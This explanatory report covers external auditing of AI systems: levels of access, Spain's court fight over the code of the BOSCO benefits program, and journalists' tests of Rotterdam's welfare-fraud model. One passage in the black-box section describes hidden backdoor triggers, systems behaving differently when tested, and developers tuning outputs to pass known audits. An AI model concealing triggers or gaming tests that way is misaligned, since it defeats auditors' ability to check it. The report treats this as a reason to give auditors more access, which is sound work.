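# Open access to AI code and training data for external testing and audit

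## What can be opened, to whom, and what it lets an auditor check

An external audit of an AI system is an examination by people who neither built it nor run it. Regulators use such audits to check whether a system obeys the law. Journalists and academics use them to find out whether it treats some people worse than others, and buyers use them to find out whether it does what its maker advertises. What auditors can conclude depends on how much access they have. Some developers publish nearly everything they have online, while others only let a few invited specialists type questions into the finished product.

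Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set beforehand. An audit may include both testing and verification. In a third-party audit, someone other than the developer or operator does the checking. Cen and Alur use that term only for auditors the audited organisation has not hired. Brundage and colleagues also include auditors the company pays, but discuss at length their concerns about how payment affects independence.

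### The parts of a system

Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer carries out. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its outputs. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Training data are the examples the model learns from. Documentation is everything written about the system, from design papers to internal test results. A developer can also let outsiders query the running system without showing them any of the rest.

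Each of these can be opened to different degrees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade what a developer might tell an evaluator about training data. At the minimal grade, the evaluator gets a list of excluded topics and websites. At the next grade, the evaluator gets the proportions of the dataset that hold "dual-use" information, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. At the top grade, the evaluator gets a breakdown by category, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and a controlled way to search the data. A developer that reports having disclosed its training data may therefore have provided anything from a short list of exclusions to searchable access.

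If a system learns from data, only the trained model determines its behaviour. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the model type, its settings and the learning algorithm, and so can the same training procedure. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor with only the data or only the procedure can run sanity checks but usually cannot determine how the finished system behaves.

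Reading a ranking formula can be a useful sanity check. Around 2017, Facebook's News Feed reportedly ranked posts with a formula that gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Someone reading the formula could have questioned the factor of five much earlier, without seeing any posts.

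### One screening program, written two ways

How much an auditor can learn from source code depends on whether the code contains the decision rule. In a hypothetical case, a city that pays a rent allowance wants a program to sort applications into those to pay at once and those to hold for an investigator.

In the first version, the program follows a regulation. Staff must hold an application if the declared income is more than 20% below the income on last year's tax return, unless someone in the household lost a job in the past twelve months. A programmer turns this into a few lines of code that compare the two incomes, check for a job loss and return "pay" or "hold". The code of a rule-based program like this one contains the decision rule, so anyone who can read code can compare it with the regulation.

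In the second version the city drops the regulation and collects 20,000 past applications, each marked with whether an investigator found a false statement. A training program adjusts the weights of a model until the model's scores fit those marks as closely as possible. From then on each new application gets a score between 0 and 1, and the city holds everything above 0.7. The source code of this learned system describes how to load the files, what kind of model to use, how to adjust the weights and where to store them. Apart from the 0.7, no line of it settles who waits for the money. The rule lies in the weights, perhaps several thousand numbers, none of which means much alone. (Some small learned models, such as a short decision tree, a person can still read. A large neural network is another matter.)

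### Levels of access

The usual terms for the kinds of access an auditor gets come from software testing and security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted them to AI and added a category, outside-the-box access, for the material that surrounds a model.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, nothing more | Run test sets; search for inputs that cause failures, by hand or automatically |
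| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs | Guide the search for failures with those probabilities |
| White-box | The weights, the intermediate values inside the model (activations), and the sensitivity of its output to small changes (gradients); freedom to train it further (fine-tuning) | Mount stronger attacks, study internal mechanisms, look for dormant abilities |
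| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Trace a fault to a dataset or a design decision; aim tests at what the developer left out |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three types, so an auditor can hold every training example and still be unable to query the model. In an intermediate arrangement that Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

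Researchers define the levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues allow it only from the de facto white-box level upward. The term "grey-box access" therefore doesn't fully specify what an auditor could do unless it comes with a list of what the access included.

### Four faults in the screening program

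Suppose the programmer of the rule-based version typed 2 instead of the regulation's 12, so that the exemption covers only job losses in the past two months. A household whose earner lost a job five months ago then waits for an investigator. An auditor with the source code finds the error in minutes, while one with black-box access finds it only by submitting an application with a large fall in income and a job loss between two and twelve months back. An auditor who knows the regulation would probably think of that test, but real benefit rules contain hundreds of such conditions, and they interact.

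In the learned version, the problem may start in the training data. Suppose one in ten applications contains a false statement in every part of the city. Investigators used to check half of all applications from the harbour district and only a tenth of those from elsewhere, and the city marked every unchecked application as honest. Of 1,000 harbour applications, they checked 500 and found 50 false statements. Of 1,000 applications from elsewhere, they checked 100 and found 10. The training data therefore puts the rate of false statements at 5% in the harbour district and 1% in the rest of the city, although the true rate is 10% in both.

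To detect this, an auditor would need both the training data and a record of which files the investigators actually opened. With the data alone, the auditor would find the 5% and the 1% and might take them for facts about the districts. Even with both, the auditor could not be sure that the finished model treats harbour residents worse, since the developers may have noticed the skew and corrected for it. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues make the same point about hiring software, where one dataset can produce a discriminatory system or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it.

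The auditor has to run the model to learn what it does. A group disparity is the difference between two groups in how often a system gives a certain result or makes a certain error. Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 applications from people born abroad and 1,000 from people born in the country, and the model holds 180 of the first group and 60 of the second. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses a standard measure of disparity called the demographic parity gap, the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups. Here it is |0.18 − 0.06| = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

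Black-box access is enough to find a gap in outcomes between groups. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration likewise said that inputs and outputs may suffice for a researcher testing whether outcomes are unlawfully discriminatory. The auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group and to run enough queries. With 1,000 applications per group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 3 percentage points. With 50 per group it is more than 12, so a gap well above 3 points could still be due to chance.

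Black-box access does not show the auditor why the gap exists. The application form may not even ask for a birthplace; the gap may arise because many immigrants live in the harbour district and the files are skewed. The other kind of disparity is in the share of honest applicants in each group whom the program wrongly holds. To compute it, the auditor needs to know who was honest, and that information is in the city's case files.

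The choice of fairness measure can decide an audit's verdict. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. The developer answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. More access would not have settled the dispute, because both sides used the same data and disagreed about which measure to apply.

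Publication can hide the last fault, a change made to the live system after its files are released. The city publishes the code and weights of its learned system in January. In March, staff lower the threshold for holding an application from 0.7 to 0.6 and publish nothing. The published files contain no error. Someone who can query only the live system may notice more held applications, but has no January version to compare it with. An auditor with access to both can run the same applications through each. An application that scores 0.65 gets "pay" from the published copy and "hold" from the live system. A thousand matching results would make a hidden change less likely but wouldn't rule it out. An inspector with the right to access the city's servers could compare the files directly.

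### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than access to a system's inputs and outputs. At the time, voluntary outside audits of leading AI systems had mostly been limited to that access, and some in the industry wanted to keep it that way. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google claimed that input/output auditing would always verify a system's performance better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues found no support for this claim.

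An auditor with only black-box access can try just a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to a large model, so they have to guess which ones matter. Some failures occur on inputs nobody thinks to test, such as those containing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour. Black-box access also keeps the auditor from examining components separately, so an unsafe model behind a good filter is hard to tell from a safe one. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

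Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least black-box access. Evidence from the trained model applies to the specific system on the market, whereas evidence from data or training procedures applies to a whole family of possible systems. Black-box testing also exposes little of the developer's technology, works before release and on hypothetical cases, and can be reused across models without a redesign, which helps if a regulator has hundreds of systems to test. They add that black-box access will not always be enough, since it cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

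The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, but they disagree about how far to trust the outputs. Cen and Alur hold that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor queries the same system the public gets and the system does not respond differently under examination. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because the software recognised the test. Goyal and colleagues treat the AI equivalent as a separate audit problem, in which a developer passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Their experiments suggest that the value of deeper access depends heavily on what the auditor is looking for. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on whether to trust the outputs, at least when the developer has something to hide.

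Even the minimum level of access carries risk for developers. With enough queries, an outsider can in theory reconstruct a trained model completely, so Cen and colleagues suggest that capping the number of queries might be appropriate.

Cen and Alur propose deciding what access to grant beyond the minimum by treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. If the screening program is presumed to comply with the law, the auditor must gather enough evidence to reject that presumption, whereas if it is presumed not to comply, the burden of proof falls on the city. The test also makes the tolerated rate of false alarms an explicit number that lawmakers can debate. Presuming noncompliance gives the city a reason to open its case files, because withholding them weakens its defence.

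### Who gets in, and by what right

Publication lets anyone repeat a check, even without a budget, a contract or the developer's permission. It also gives competitors and fraudsters access, and published training data may contain people's private information. NTIA lists the main dangers of third-party access as leaks of trade secrets (commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential) and of safety controls, exposure of sensitive personal data, and lawsuits against researchers. It cites the first two as reasons to vet researchers before they see certain components.

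Some access is therefore limited to particular groups. Vetted researchers have an authority's approval to receive data that the public cannot see, often inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that lets people analyse data but not freely copy them out. Regulators may have powers of inspection, along with duties of secrecy. *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, a set of slides by Cen and Alur, quotes the article of the EU AI Act that requires authorities to protect trade secrets, "including source code". An expert witness may examine a program under a protective order, by which a court limits who sees the material and what they may do with it. Invited evaluators get access because the developer has chosen them.

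Access also needs a legal basis, which varies independently of who receives it. For example, a court can order publication to everybody, and a company can give a regulator access when no law requires it. A statute applies continuously to every organisation it covers, but only for the items and purposes it specifies. A court order can open material that no statute mentions, though usually for only one dispute. Voluntary release can go further than either, but lasts only as long as the developer chooses.

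According to a rough map by Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically get white-box access, trusted third parties get grey-box, regulators get grey- or white-box, and academics, civil society and users get black-box. For the leading AI models, this overstates the access third parties get. In December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had the same access as any member of the public, a select few had early or privileged access, and grey- and white-box access remained highly limited. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less to test it, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

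In 2026 a few invited groups got more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought, the working text that a model produces before its answer. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff of METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) provides for six people over four months. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected internal evaluations. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* cautions that this is not comparable to what an employee can see. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't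 be enough* (2026) had expected the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Auditors get this access only if the companies invite them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

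## Spain: source code of the BOSCO benefits program

Someone who wants to examine a government's program may be in a stronger position than an evaluator who depends on a company's invitation, because freedom-of-information laws let anyone request material that public bodies hold. In Spain, it was unclear whether that right covered source code until September 2025, when the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a nonprofit that monitors Spanish public institutions, won the case after first requesting the code in 2018.

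BOSCO is a rule-based program, and the rules it is meant to apply are Spain's regulations on the discount.

### How BOSCO decides

The Supreme Court's judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), describes how the discount, known as the *bono social*, works. "Vulnerable" consumers get 35% off the energy charge, and "severely vulnerable" ones get 50% off. Most people qualify by income, under a limit that depends on a public income index and household size. The limit can be higher if, for example, someone in the home has a disability or has suffered gender violence. Some groups qualify for the basic discount whatever they earn, including large families, recipients of the minimum living income, and pensioners on the minimum retirement or permanent-incapacity pension.

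People apply to an electricity supplier for the benefit. Once the paperwork is complete, the supplier has five working days to enter the household's details into BOSCO, which the energy ministry put into service in November 2017. BOSCO checks them against official databases, including those of the tax agency and the social security system. It then displays one of three results: the applicant meets the requirements, the applicant does not meet them, or BOSCO could not complete the check. The supplier passes on the result without seeing the income or pension records. BOSCO gives no reason for a rejection. A household that disagrees can complain to the consumer services.

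Applicants' accounts led Civio to suspect the program. FSFE (2026), a European association that campaigns for free software, describes a woman whose application BOSCO automatically discarded. Civio asked for the code to find out whether such accounts were true and whether BOSCO had other faults.

Civio told the court that BOSCO was wrongly refusing widows and asking large families for consent that the rules did not require. Normally, every household member over 14 has to consent before the supplier can process the application. For large families, a ministerial order limits that procedure to those seeking the higher discount for severe vulnerability. A large family that qualified automatically for the basic discount could therefore lose it because of a missing signature that it did not have to provide.

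The judgment does not explain how the widows' error arose. One possible cause is a badly placed condition. A widow's pension is neither a retirement nor an incapacity pension, so a widow may have to qualify by income. The program might have recognised her as a pensioner, found that she had the wrong kind of pension, and refused her without checking her income. This is a guess, but someone with the code could check it quickly. No court has confirmed either error, and the Supreme Court recorded both as Civio's claims.

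The take-up figures also don't show how many people BOSCO wrongly refused. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (July 2019) reported 1.1 million recipients out of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries, or 20%. The previous government had expected 2.5 million people to receive the discount, and 1.1 million is 44% of that. Civio blamed the low take-up on the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals, as well as on the software. If the paperwork deters someone from applying, BOSCO never assesses them.

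### From the request to the Supreme Court

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the Ministry for the Ecological Transition for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of the tests that compared the program with that specification, the source code then in use, and any other document that would explain how the program worked. The ministry did not answer, which in Spain counts as a refusal. Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, the national freedom-of-information authority. The ministry argued to the council that source code was not public information, because a program is neither "content" nor a "document". It also wanted to withhold the specification, saying that the document listed security requirements.

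In February 2019, the Council told the ministry to release everything requested except the source code, which it considered protected by intellectual property law. It found that the ministry had invoked national and public security with hardly any argument, and that reading a specification would not give anyone access to applicants' data.

The ministry handed over two documents. The "functional analysis" describes what the program does and how. The other sets out test cases, meaning the situations an applicant may be in and how the program would respond to each. Both are online in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

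Civio went to court to get the code and lost twice. In December 2021 the judge at first instance held that the two documents showed how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly, and that the allegation of errors was therefore unfounded. That reasoning is weak, because a specification describes what the programmers were supposed to build. If one of them types 2 where the rule has 12, as in the rent-allowance example, the specification will still be correct. The judge also held that when BOSCO could not check an application, this did not count as a refusal, since the applicant then had to supply documents. But under the ministerial order, the supplier must reject the application in that situation and pass on the reason.

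The Audiencia Nacional, the court that heard the appeal, upheld the decision in April 2024 and ordered Civio to pay costs. By then the Transparency Council was changing its position. It favoured access to public algorithms in other cases decided that year, and when Civio's case reached the Supreme Court, it withdrew as an opposing party, leaving only the State's lawyers to defend the refusal.

### The balancing test

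Spain's 2013 transparency law lists twelve interests that can justify withholding information, from national security to environmental protection. Even when one of them applies, a refusal must still be justified and proportionate in the particular case under Article 14.2, and the decision-maker must consider whether a stronger public or private interest favours release. The Supreme Court reads these limits narrowly because the law defines the right of access broadly.

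According to the Supreme Court, the Audiencia Nacional had skipped the second stage when it considered security. The Audiencia Nacional had accepted that releasing the code carried risks and concluded from this that the ministry could withhold it. It had also cited three other limits, including economic and monetary policy, without explaining how they related to an electricity discount.

When the Supreme Court balanced the interests itself, it gave great weight to BOSCO's purpose. The program decides who gets a benefit for people who struggle to pay for electricity, without an official taking part or giving reasons. Spain had no independent authority that checked such programs, so outside scrutiny depended heavily on access to the code. The Court also considered who was asking and why. Spanish law doesn't require a reason for a request, but a reason can help in the balancing, and Civio wanted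 to check whether the program followed the regulations. The Court described Civio as a social watchdog, a status that the European Court of Human Rights considers when deciding whether someone has a right to official information.

### Copyright, and why ownership mattered

Civio first argued that BOSCO had no copyright. Spanish law excludes legislation and official acts from protection, and Civio regarded the code as a translation of legislation into a programming language. The Court disagreed, reasoning that BOSCO is a tool for checking whether people meet the legal requirements and that copyright covers it like any other computer program. Civio conceded the point at the hearing.

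The State still lost on copyright, largely because it owned the program. Copyright gives creators a temporary monopoly so that they can recover their investment and have a reason to keep creating. The State wrote BOSCO because electricity legislation required such a tool, and the program serves a public task outside the competitive market. The Court concluded that the usual reasons for protection were much weaker here, and that the risk of unauthorised copying alone did not justify refusing access. The ministry could reduce that risk by attaching conditions to access, such as a ban on redistribution or a duty of confidentiality.

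This part of the reasoning would help a requester much less against a private vendor that earns its income from licences. Defence lawyers in the United States have faced this obstacle with DNA-analysis software.

### Does publishing code endanger security?

The State's security case rested on two expert reports. In the first, the official in charge of the unit that runs BOSCO warned about "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are undiscovered flaws with no patch. An attacker who could study the code might find one and exploit it unnoticed. The attacker might then read or alter applicants' records, including their income, disabilities and status as victims of gender violence, or try to reach other databases the industry ministry was responsible for. The official also listed phishing in the ministry's name and using its computers to mine cryptocurrency as possible harms. The second report, from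 the National Cryptologic Centre, concluded that disclosing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe.

Attackers do look for undiscovered flaws and mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers, so these arguments are more ordinary than Civio suggested when it called them "bizarre". The Supreme Court took the risk as established, partly because an appeal of this kind does not reopen questions of fact, and considered what followed from it.

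Its best answer concerns how general the claim was. If disclosure makes every application more vulnerable, then the objection applies to every request for source code. Accepting it would turn public security into an absolute veto, although the legislature had made it a limit that authorities must weigh case by case. The Court found that the State had not described the risks specifically enough. It also considered them confined to a narrow operation, the electricity discount, which the State's own lawyers called merely auxiliary. (The expert's warning about other databases does not fit easily with that.)

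The Court also argued that disclosure could improve security, because an agency that expects outsiders to read its code has a reason to write it more carefully, and independent readers can find flaws that its own staff missed. It admitted that this benefit was as hypothetical as the danger. It pointed to Radar COVID, the Spanish contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published during the pandemic, and to European data-protection guidelines from 2020 that called for contact-tracing apps to have open code. The comparison is limited because a contact-tracing app does not consult people's tax records, and an intruder in BOSCO might find much more. Still, the example shows that the Spanish government had been able to publish the code of a sensitive application when it wanted to.

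A specific objection would have been harder to answer. If one file contained a password or revealed how BOSCO connects to the tax agency, the ministry could have asked to withhold that file under Article 16 of the transparency law. Civio had itself asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that makes the decision. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) criticises the government for never explaining why it could not release a version without the sensitive parts. The State replied that its objections applied to the whole program and that Civio had not shown which parts could safely be released. The Supreme Court did not have to decide the point because it granted access to the code without limiting it to certain parts.

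The Court rejected the objection about personal data because the special rules on such data apply only when the requested information itself contains it. Applicants' records are stored in the databases that BOSCO queries, not in its code. The Court therefore treated the risk of an intruder reaching those records as part of the security question.

### Are the published rules enough?

The State argued that the code was irrelevant because the legality of a decision depends on the law and not on the program. The conditions for the discount are public, in the Electricity Sector Act and a royal decree. Even if BOSCO malfunctioned, a person it refused could show that they met those conditions, and a court could then correct the decision. Both lower courts had accepted this argument.

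The Supreme Court noted that refused applicants receive no reasons. The decree lets them complain, but they would not know whether BOSCO had used the wrong income or household size, or left out their pension. The supplier cannot tell them, since it sees only the result. The Court held that BOSCO automatically determines whether someone gets the discount, although the State had described it as an instrument that suppliers consult. The Court also noted that Spain's data-protection agency had similarly classified BOSCO's output in November 2024 as an automated individual decision under EU law. The reasons for such a decision are in the parameters that the programmers wrote into the code.

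The State's argument works for applicants who know they qualify and are willing to contest a refusal, but it does little for a widow who assumes that her refusal was correct. It also treats each refusal separately, although a faulty condition in the program affects everyone in the same situation, which the Court called a multiplier effect. The condition could remain in place even after many successful complaints. The Court concluded that a functional description was not enough, because only the code allows an exact check of whether the program's instructions match the regulations.

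### How far the right extends

Civio presented the ruling as applying to any program that public bodies use and that affects citizens. The Court was more cautious, holding that transparency about automated decisions "may require, on occasion" access to the source code. Another agency can therefore still argue that its case is different, and would have a better chance if the program did not determine individual rights, included reasons with its results, or belonged to a company.

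The judgment also fits rule-based programs better than learned ones. The Court describes an algorithm as a chain of pre-established instructions and expects the code to reveal the criteria for a decision, which is right for BOSCO. For a learned system, an outsider would also need the model. Requests in the Netherlands have led to the release of both model and data. The Court cites a Spanish equality law of 2022 that mentions training data, but under that law public administrations only have to encourage safeguards against bias where technically feasible.

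France's Digital Republic Law of October 2016 settled part of what Civio had to litigate. It added source code to the list of administrative documents that people can request from public bodies, so a French ministry cannot argue, as the Spanish one did at first, that code is not a document. The law also requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm was used to make an individual decision about them, and to explain its main rules if they ask.

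The French exceptions are substantial, however. Public bodies can withhold code if its release would harm public security or the security of government information systems, and the law also protects trade secrets and third parties' copyright. A French requester is worse off than Civio in one respect, because French law names information-system security as a ground for refusal and has no general clause like Article 14.2 requiring officials to weigh it against a stronger interest in disclosure. The Spanish State had to argue that the risk of hacking came under the general heading of "public security", and it lost when the Court weighed that risk against the public interest.

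### Waiting for the code

The judgment declared Civio's right to the code and ordered the State to provide it. According to Civio's management report for 2025, it still did not have the code at the end of that year and made enforcing the ruling a goal for 2026. Such delays are common in Spain. By Civio's count in the same report, central government breached transparency rulings 324 times between 2015 and March 2025, and regional and local bodies did so 942 times.

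In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which finances litigation on digital rights, announced a grant of €25,000 to Civio. Vink (2026) explained in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio would use the grant to file new requests based on the judgment, including for algorithms in social security and the public employment services, document which agencies were resisting, and choose two or three cases for further litigation. Vink did not mention whether the ministry had delivered BOSCO's code to Civio. This remains unclear, and there is no known audit of the code.

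If the ministry hands over the code without restrictions, Civio can publish it and any programmer can repeat the check. But the judgment suggests the ministry could impose confidentiality, in which case other programmers could not verify Civio's findings and Civio may have to ask the public to trust them.

An auditor would also need to know which version of the code they had. Civio asked in 2018 for the code then in use. The ministerial order on how suppliers use BOSCO was last amended in October 2022, according to the consolidated text in the official gazette (BOE, 2017), so the program may have changed too. The current code could show whether widows and large families get the right answer now. To find out why BOSCO rejected an applicant in 2018, the auditor would need the 2018 code and the rules in force at the time.

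With the right version of the program, the auditor could run invented households through it and compare each result with the decree. This would expose a misplaced condition or a wrong income limit, but not a supplier's typing error or an out-of-date record at the tax agency, because BOSCO can apply every rule correctly and still refuse someone if its data are wrong. To find those errors, an auditor would need real applications and the records that BOSCO consulted, and Civio had told the Court that it was not asking for applicants' data.

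## The Netherlands: welfare-fraud models opened with their data

Civio needed seven years to win a right to BOSCO's source code. Source code alone would not have been enough to test a learned model, but journalists in the Netherlands obtained more. Rotterdam released the trained model it had used to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine, and accidentally released the training data too. Amsterdam shared several versions of a similar model and ran the journalists' tests on its own records.

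Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, led both investigations. Its main partner for Rotterdam in 2023 was the magazine WIRED. It worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw on Amsterdam in 2025.

### What Rotterdam handed over

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and each year calls some of them in to check that they are still entitled. In 2017 it began using a model from the consultancy Accenture to choose some of the people to call in. The city took over development of the model in 2018 and stopped using it in 2021.

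The journalists sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam first released the model's training code, a list of input variables with their relative importance, its own performance evaluations and the handbook its data scientists used. It handed over the trained model only after about a year of negotiation, when it faced possible court action.

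Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, recounts that the city instead sent histograms showing how many people had each value of a variable. The charts came as a web page, and the code that drew them contained the underlying records. Rotterdam later said that "this should not have happened" and reported the disclosure to its privacy officer.

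The records described 12,707 people whom the city had investigated. They contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. They also lacked labels showing whether investigators had found a violation, and this limited the audit more than any other gap.

Few journalists who request this kind of access get it. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes US agencies that routinely refuse such requests because a private company built the system. Rotterdam had been developing its model in-house for years before releasing it, so it probably had fewer vendor secrets to protect.

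### From 315 attributes to a score

The model was a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 small decision trees. Each tree contains up to nine yes-or-no questions about a recipient, such as whether the person is female, and the answers lead to a number. The training program built the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it. To score someone, the software adds up the numbers from all 500 trees and scales the total to a value between 0 and 1. Rotterdam ranked its recipients by this score and typically called in the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores.

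The 315 inputs included age, gender, the length of the person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city. WIRED's article, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), counts 54 inputs that recorded caseworkers' judgements. The system stored any general comment by a caseworker as a 1 and an empty field as a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

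Code and documentation can expose a conversion like that. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier story based on the source code, described the kinds of details that went into the system, from addresses to hobbies. But the code does not contain the model's 500 trees, so it cannot show how the model uses those details. One branch may lead men to questions about language and women to questions about children, so being male can raise one person's score and lower another's.

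The age variable shows what the variable list, the model and the training data each added. Rotterdam's own list ranked age as by far the most important variable, but such a ranking does not show whether being young or being old raises the score. The journalists ran the model and found that being young raised it. The training data then gave them a reason to distrust this result, because the model had learned its strongest pattern from data with very few young people. Only 52 of the 12,707 people were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

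The code could also have misled a reader. It included a script for testing whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run this script, although it had done similar tests.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Braun and colleagues tested the variables in two ways. In the first, they scored the real records, labelled the top 10% of scores "high risk", as Rotterdam's script did, and compared groups. This is the same comparison as the demographic parity gap in the rent-allowance example. If women score higher, the cause may be their gender or another difference between the men and women in the data, such as age.

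The second test isolated the effect of a single variable. To test gender, the journalists made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and left the other variables unchanged. They then scored both copies, so any difference between a person's two scores could come only from gender. For the number of children, they made one copy for each possible number. For variables with thousands of values, such as days at the current address, they tested only a few values.

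Some attributes cannot be changed alone. For example, a parent must have at least one child. The journalists found more than 130 such dependencies in the code and data and changed the linked variables together. A few of the resulting profiles were still improbable, such as someone over 60 with a small child. The model's scores for these profiles are weak evidence of how it treated real recipients.

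The two tests often gave different answers. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the journalists changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from things that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone produced a gap of almost 0.02, so other characteristics of the women in the data lowered their scores and hid part of the effect. Comparing groups alone would have given the wrong direction for the effect of gender in an artificial dataset that the journalists also tested, where the model flagged men slightly more often than women even though being female raised the score.

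Language had a larger effect. About 20 of the model's variables concerned it, and the model flagged people 2.22 times as often when the journalists changed the data so that everyone spoke poor Dutch as when they changed it so that everyone spoke good Dutch. The Netherlands' human rights institute regards selection by language as indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

To show how attributes combine, the journalists started with the profile of a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed it step by step into that of "Sara", a single mother with money problems. In the risk ranking, 30,000 is the highest position, and people above about 27,000 could expect a check.

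| Change | Places moved | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 16,815 |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The positions are approximate because Rotterdam gave the journalists only the mean and spread of its real scores, so they had to simulate the list of 30,000. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes. But the general pattern holds beyond Sara's case. When the journalists gave everyone in the training data the attributes of a migrant mother, more than 26% fell in the high-risk group, more than five times as many as when they gave everyone the attributes of a single Dutch man.

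### Accuracy and the missing labels

Without the labels, the journalists could not measure accuracy themselves and had to use Rotterdam's evaluations. The city had found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21% of cases, so the rate among people the model picked would have been roughly 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, looked at a chart comparing the offenders the model caught with the people it wrongly flagged, and called its performance "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the city's figure is right, but even at 32%, about two out of three people the model picked would have done nothing wrong.

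The gap matters even more for the findings on discrimination. If young people broke the rules more often, an accurate model would also flag them more often. Testing whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more than others requires the share of law-abiding people it flagged in each group. That share cannot be calculated without the labels, which Rotterdam declined to provide. The journalists showed that the model gave people higher scores for being young, female or weak in Dutch, but could not show that it was wrong about those groups more often.

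Even labels would have been an imperfect measure of violations. Rotterdam had found its past cases through random checks, anonymous tips and themed campaigns, such as checking all men in one postcode. The recorded rate of violations therefore partly reflects where investigators looked, as with the harbour district in the rent-allowance example.

### Records on people who never agreed to an audit

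Rotterdam's objection to releasing the records was serious. The records described debts, addiction, mental health and relationships, which people had disclosed to the city to get benefits. Leaving out names does not make a record with 315 attributes anonymous. A former partner who knew someone's age, number of children and time at an address could probably find that person's record and read the rest.

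The journalists moved the data to a secure location, restricted access and consulted privacy experts and media lawyers. They decided to keep it for the analysis, relying on the journalism exemptions in European data-protection law, and to delete it after publication. Rotterdam also asked them to delete it. For a chart of 1,000 individual scores, they shifted each score slightly so that nobody could recognise themselves or a neighbour by the exact number.

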